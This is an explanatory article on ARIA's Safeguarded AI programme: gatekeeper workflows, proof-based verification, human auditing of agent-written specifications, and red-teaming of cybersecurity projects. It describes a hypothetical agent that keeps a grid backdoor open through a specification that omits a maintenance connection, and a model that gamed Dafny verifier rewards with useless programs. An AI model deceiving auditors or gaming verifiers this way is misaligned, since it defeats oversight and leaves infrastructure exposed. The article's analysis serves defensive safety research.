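The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds the programme. In *Dominic Cummings’ "moonshot" agency awarded £52m to US tech firms*, Amin and Wichers trace the agency to 2022 and describe it as a British version of DARPA. David Dalrymple, the lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, was the programme's first director and published its plan, or "programme thesis", in February 2024. Nora Ammann succeeded him and published a new thesis in May 2026.

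### The gatekeeper

Dalrymple's plan centred on a *gatekeeper*. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) describes the gatekeeper as an AI that keeps other AI agents within agreed limits for a particular application, such as balancing an electricity grid. In Dalrymple's thesis, the gatekeeper is a workflow of people, AI systems and a proof checker. Developers would start with a frontier model, one of the most capable general AI systems, and train copies of it for different jobs.

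| Task | Who does it | Who checks it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Modelling | AI systems draft changes to the world model from papers, data and conversations with scientists | Teams of people audit every change |
| Specification | Groups of affected people weigh risks and benefits, and an AI turns their conclusions into a formal specification | People audit every change |
| Training | Developers train an AI to do the task and to be easy to verify | Other AI systems look for a safety proof or for cases where the AI fails |
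| Proof | AI systems search for a proof that the trained AI is safe enough | A proof checker that has its own proof of correctness |
| Deployment | Groups of affected people decide whether to go ahead | The proof checker must already have accepted the AI |
| Monitoring | Software compares incoming data with the world model | People investigate anomalies, and a backup policy can take over |

On the island, an AI might read the storm records and propose that the world model include the possibility of two power lines failing at once. An engineer would accept or reject this change, much as programmers review each other's code.

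The proof would have to show that the risk stays below the threshold for every starting condition in a set, and people would audit that set along with the rest of the specification.

Dalrymple also limited the AI systems that would help with models and specifications to roughly human ability, while the AI doing the task and the AI searching for proofs could be far more capable than people. This partly answers the regress argument about AI-built world models, because people would audit the work of systems no more capable than themselves. The auditors could still miss mistakes, just as the programmers in Kaufman and Murali's experiment missed half of the incorrect postconditions.

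AI might not be able to find the proofs, so Dalrymple's revised thesis also allowed weaker evidence, including risk estimates that are guaranteed to become correct only if the computer runs long enough. He wanted a single organisation to do the machine-learning work under strict security, because the same methods could help people misuse AI.

The larger aim was an international agreement to use frontier AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees until the world had good defences against dangerous AI. Dalrymple used a simple game theory model to compare the options. In his account, the common view at the time was that the research would take 30 years and allow only 3% of the profit of unrestricted AI in the meantime, which would make an agreement unattractive. If a successful programme changed those expectations to 13 years and 6%, cooperation would become a Nash equilibrium,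 meaning that no party could gain by backing out alone. But in a game of this type, everyone refusing to cooperate is also an equilibrium.

### Why the plan changed

In June 2025, ARIA invited proposals for the machine-learning organisation, which was to receive £18 million. It cancelled the award that November, shortly before applications closed. In an interview with ARIA, Dalrymple said every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought general models would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway, and that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants. ARIA moved the £18 million to the programme's tools instead.

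This saved the programme from paying for abilities that AI companies were already developing, but the programme gave up some control over how capable the modelling systems would be. A publicly funded organisation could have kept them near human ability. Under the new plan, people will audit the work of whatever commercial models are available, and Ammann's thesis sets no limit on how capable those models may be.

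ARIA also cancelled the next round of funding for applications that control physical equipment. The original idea was to give people a much safer way to use advanced AI than a general chatbot. ARIA now says that rapid progress has disproved its hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". A gatekeeper on the island's grid still protects the islanders from their own controller's mistakes, but it doesn't stop someone elsewhere from attacking them with an AI that has no gatekeeper.

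Ammann's thesis similarly describes timely international agreement on gatekeepers as less likely than before, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple has stayed on as a technical adviser.

Ammann's £20 million call for cybersecurity proposals, published in May 2026, argues that proof could give defenders a lasting advantage against attacks that work only by sending data to running code. If people can specify everything the code may do and prove that it does nothing else, "there is nothing left for the attacker to find". The argument doesn't cover attackers who trick an employee, tamper with a supplier's software or exploit a badly configured system. The call estimates that the attacks proof could prevent account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks.

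Cybersecurity is also an easier test of guaranteed-safe AI than the island's grid, because the world model doesn't have to cover the weather or people's habits. The new projects can therefore show whether small teams can get specifications right, but they will provide much less evidence about whether people can judge a model of the physical world.

### Agents write and people audit

Under the new plan, fleets of AI agents write formal models, code and proofs, while people steer the work and audit the specifications and assumptions. As agents do more of the proving, Ammann writes, "the trust base concentrates into the specs".

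The agents would work in a shared database that can require a proof before it accepts a change. Any theorem stored this way is true if the proof checker works and the axioms are sound, so people could rely on thousands of theorems without reading their proofs.

The thesis lists six ways in which tools could help people do this.

| Aim | What people do | How the tools should help |
| --- | --- | --- |
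| Authoring | Develop models, specifications and research plans with AI | Let them move between ordinary language, diagrams and formal statements |
| Elicitation | Work out and explain what they want | Bring out knowledge that people haven't put into words, or that different groups hold |
| Auditing | Decide whether specifications and assumptions deserve trust | Show edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions |
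| Scalable oversight | Understand and direct work that moves much faster than they are used to | Point to what most needs attention and record where each choice came from |
| Iteration | Revise plans, models, specifications and guarantees as they learn more | Provide a way of working that suits the project |
| Runtime monitoring | Respond when the real system departs from the model | Compare observations with the model and report possible dangers |

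Auditing has the most direct experimental support. In a small study by Fakhoury and colleagues, a few informative examples helped programmers choose the right program.

Scalable oversight is riskier because the tool selects which clauses people read. A good tool could make them much more likely to read a faulty clause than random sampling would, but a tool that misses the same errors as the AI that wrote the clause might never show it to them. Checking some clauses at random as well would partly guard against this.

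### How much a small team can check

If these tools succeed, according to Ammann's thesis, a small human team could reliably audit the work of "a much larger agent fleet". The thesis includes no figures for the number of agents or the work per person, but the cybersecurity call gives some idea of the scale. Each project is expected to have two to four people, £2.5–3.5 million in total and up to £200,000 of computing per eight-week sprint. The team builds and verifies a component in the first six weeks. An independent red team attacks it in the seventh, and the builders review the results and choose their next target in the eighth.

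Verifying seL4, the operating-system kernel that survived the helicopter tests, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. A six-week sprint by four people is about half a person-year, enough to verify roughly 170 lines at that rate. To verify something as large as seL4 in one sprint, AI would have to do about 98% of the work.

AI can already do some of the work of writing code and proving that it meets a specification. The call cites the vericoding benchmark, on which general language models solved 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verifier for Rust programs) and 27% in Lean. But the benchmark supplies the specifications, which Ammann wants people to audit.

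That part could be manageable if specifications stay short. Ammann's thesis cites a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own. Four people each reading 100 lines a day would need 40 working days to read that much code, but the six-week building phase has only 30. They could read a 1,600-line specification in four days, if it covered everything that mattered.

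A short specification can still leave out something important. Ammann's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026), a letter to potential applicants, describes how a team used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean. The team proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data. Users need this from decompression, but a program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy the specification. Someone has to notice that the specification doesn't require the compressed file to be smaller. Ammann acknowledges that getting specifications and assumptions right for a real system, at scale, "remains genuinely hard".

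Applicants for the cybersecurity funding must therefore explain how they will check that "the claim being proved is the claim that matters in practice". They must also publish their specifications and proofs so that outsiders can inspect them. ARIA plans to put applicants in touch with operators of critical infrastructure, who may know of conditions that a software team wouldn't think of.

### The return of the red team

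The red team is there because the specification may be incomplete, the list of threats may omit a real attack, or an assumption may fail once the system is in use. It can watch the builders throughout the sprint, and it reports how it broke the system or what it tried.

Dalrymple criticised red-teaming in a 2024 thesis because it gives very little assurance about cases the testers haven't tried. ARIA now plans to spend £2–3 million on it. These positions are compatible because red-teaming, though still a form of output evaluation, no longer has to supply the whole safety case. The proof excludes the failures that the specification covers, so the testers can concentrate on what the specification leaves out. When they find a gap, the builders can correct the specification and prove the system safe against every attack of that kind.

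The red team may also be short of time. Under the call, it was expected to work with three to five teams at once, but ARIA now lists eight cybersecurity projects. If all eight keep to the same schedule, the red team will have to attack eight systems in one week.

A verified system can also still depend on judgments of outputs. One of the call's example targets is software that makes every AI output pass through a series of checks before it reaches a user or operates a tool. The proof would show that no output can bypass the checks, but not that the checks recognise harmful outputs, and a check might itself be an AI model trained on human ratings. The proof would still be useful, because even a good check can't stop an output that bypasses it.

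### Dependence on the agents

Ammann's thesis is based on the assumption that agents can be very useful in formal work "without needing to be blindly trusted". Ammann acknowledges that the size of the benefit "still depends on how aligned and reliable these systems are", and leaves open whether to assume that people will still be able to steer frontier models reasonably well through 2030.

A proof checker rejects false proofs whoever wrote them, but under the new plan, agents also help to write the specifications and models, and may help to decide which parts people read. An agent trying to keep a way into the island's grid could draft a firewall specification that doesn't mention the maintenance connection, write code that leaves the connection open, and submit a valid proof that the code meets the specification. Only someone who knew about the connection, or an attacker who found it, would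 expose the problem.

People have to read more when they can trust the agents less. If they trust an agent to draft an honest specification, they can concentrate on unusual cases. Otherwise, they need to examine every clause and look for missing ones, so four people can audit much less in six weeks.

Dalrymple hopes that AI companies will use the programme's open-source tools to train future models. He argues that a proof checker is harder to cheat than ordinary tests, because the code must be correct in every case, not just the tested ones. This is true as long as the specification is good, but one language model trained with rewards from Dafny's verifier learned to exploit weak specifications by writing programs that did nothing useful. Training on proof tasks could therefore teach agents to find gaps in specifications as well as to write better proofs.

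Another example in the cybersecurity call depends less on the agents' intentions. The designers would prove that an agent can't exceed its permissions, as *AI Security Priorities* also suggests, and the proof would hold even if an attacker took over the agent. People would still have to choose the permissions well, because an agent allowed to operate the batteries can cause a blackout while staying within its permissions.

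### Evidence so far

The programme has produced more groundwork than tests of its central claim. ARIA lists 22 theory projects, which together are meant to produce a dissertation-length definition of languages for world models, specifications, controllers and proof certificates. University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports nine teams across the UK in the original applications strand.

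One of the application teams, SAILS, studies medicine supply chains. ARIA reports that the team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply-chain processes and identified promising uses for the approach. The interviews are evidence of how much human work can come before a specification, even in a field with established procedures. In its account, ARIA doesn't mention a controller with a proven bound on risk, or a comparison between auditing specifications and judging plans.

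The eight cybersecurity projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Under the published timetable, the first sprint began on 1 September 2026 and the red team's first week of attacks falls in mid-October, so there are no results from the attacks yet. ARIA is still accepting proposals from more teams and reviews them every quarter, though it may fund none in a given round.

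The projects run until the end of November 2027, which leaves time for about seven sprints. If ARIA publishes the red team's reports alongside the specifications and proofs, researchers could count how many successful attacks exploited a gap in the specification, a false assumption or a fault in the proof checker. They could also compare the gaps the builders found during their own audits with those only the attackers found. That would directly measure how well small teams do the job the programme now gives to people.
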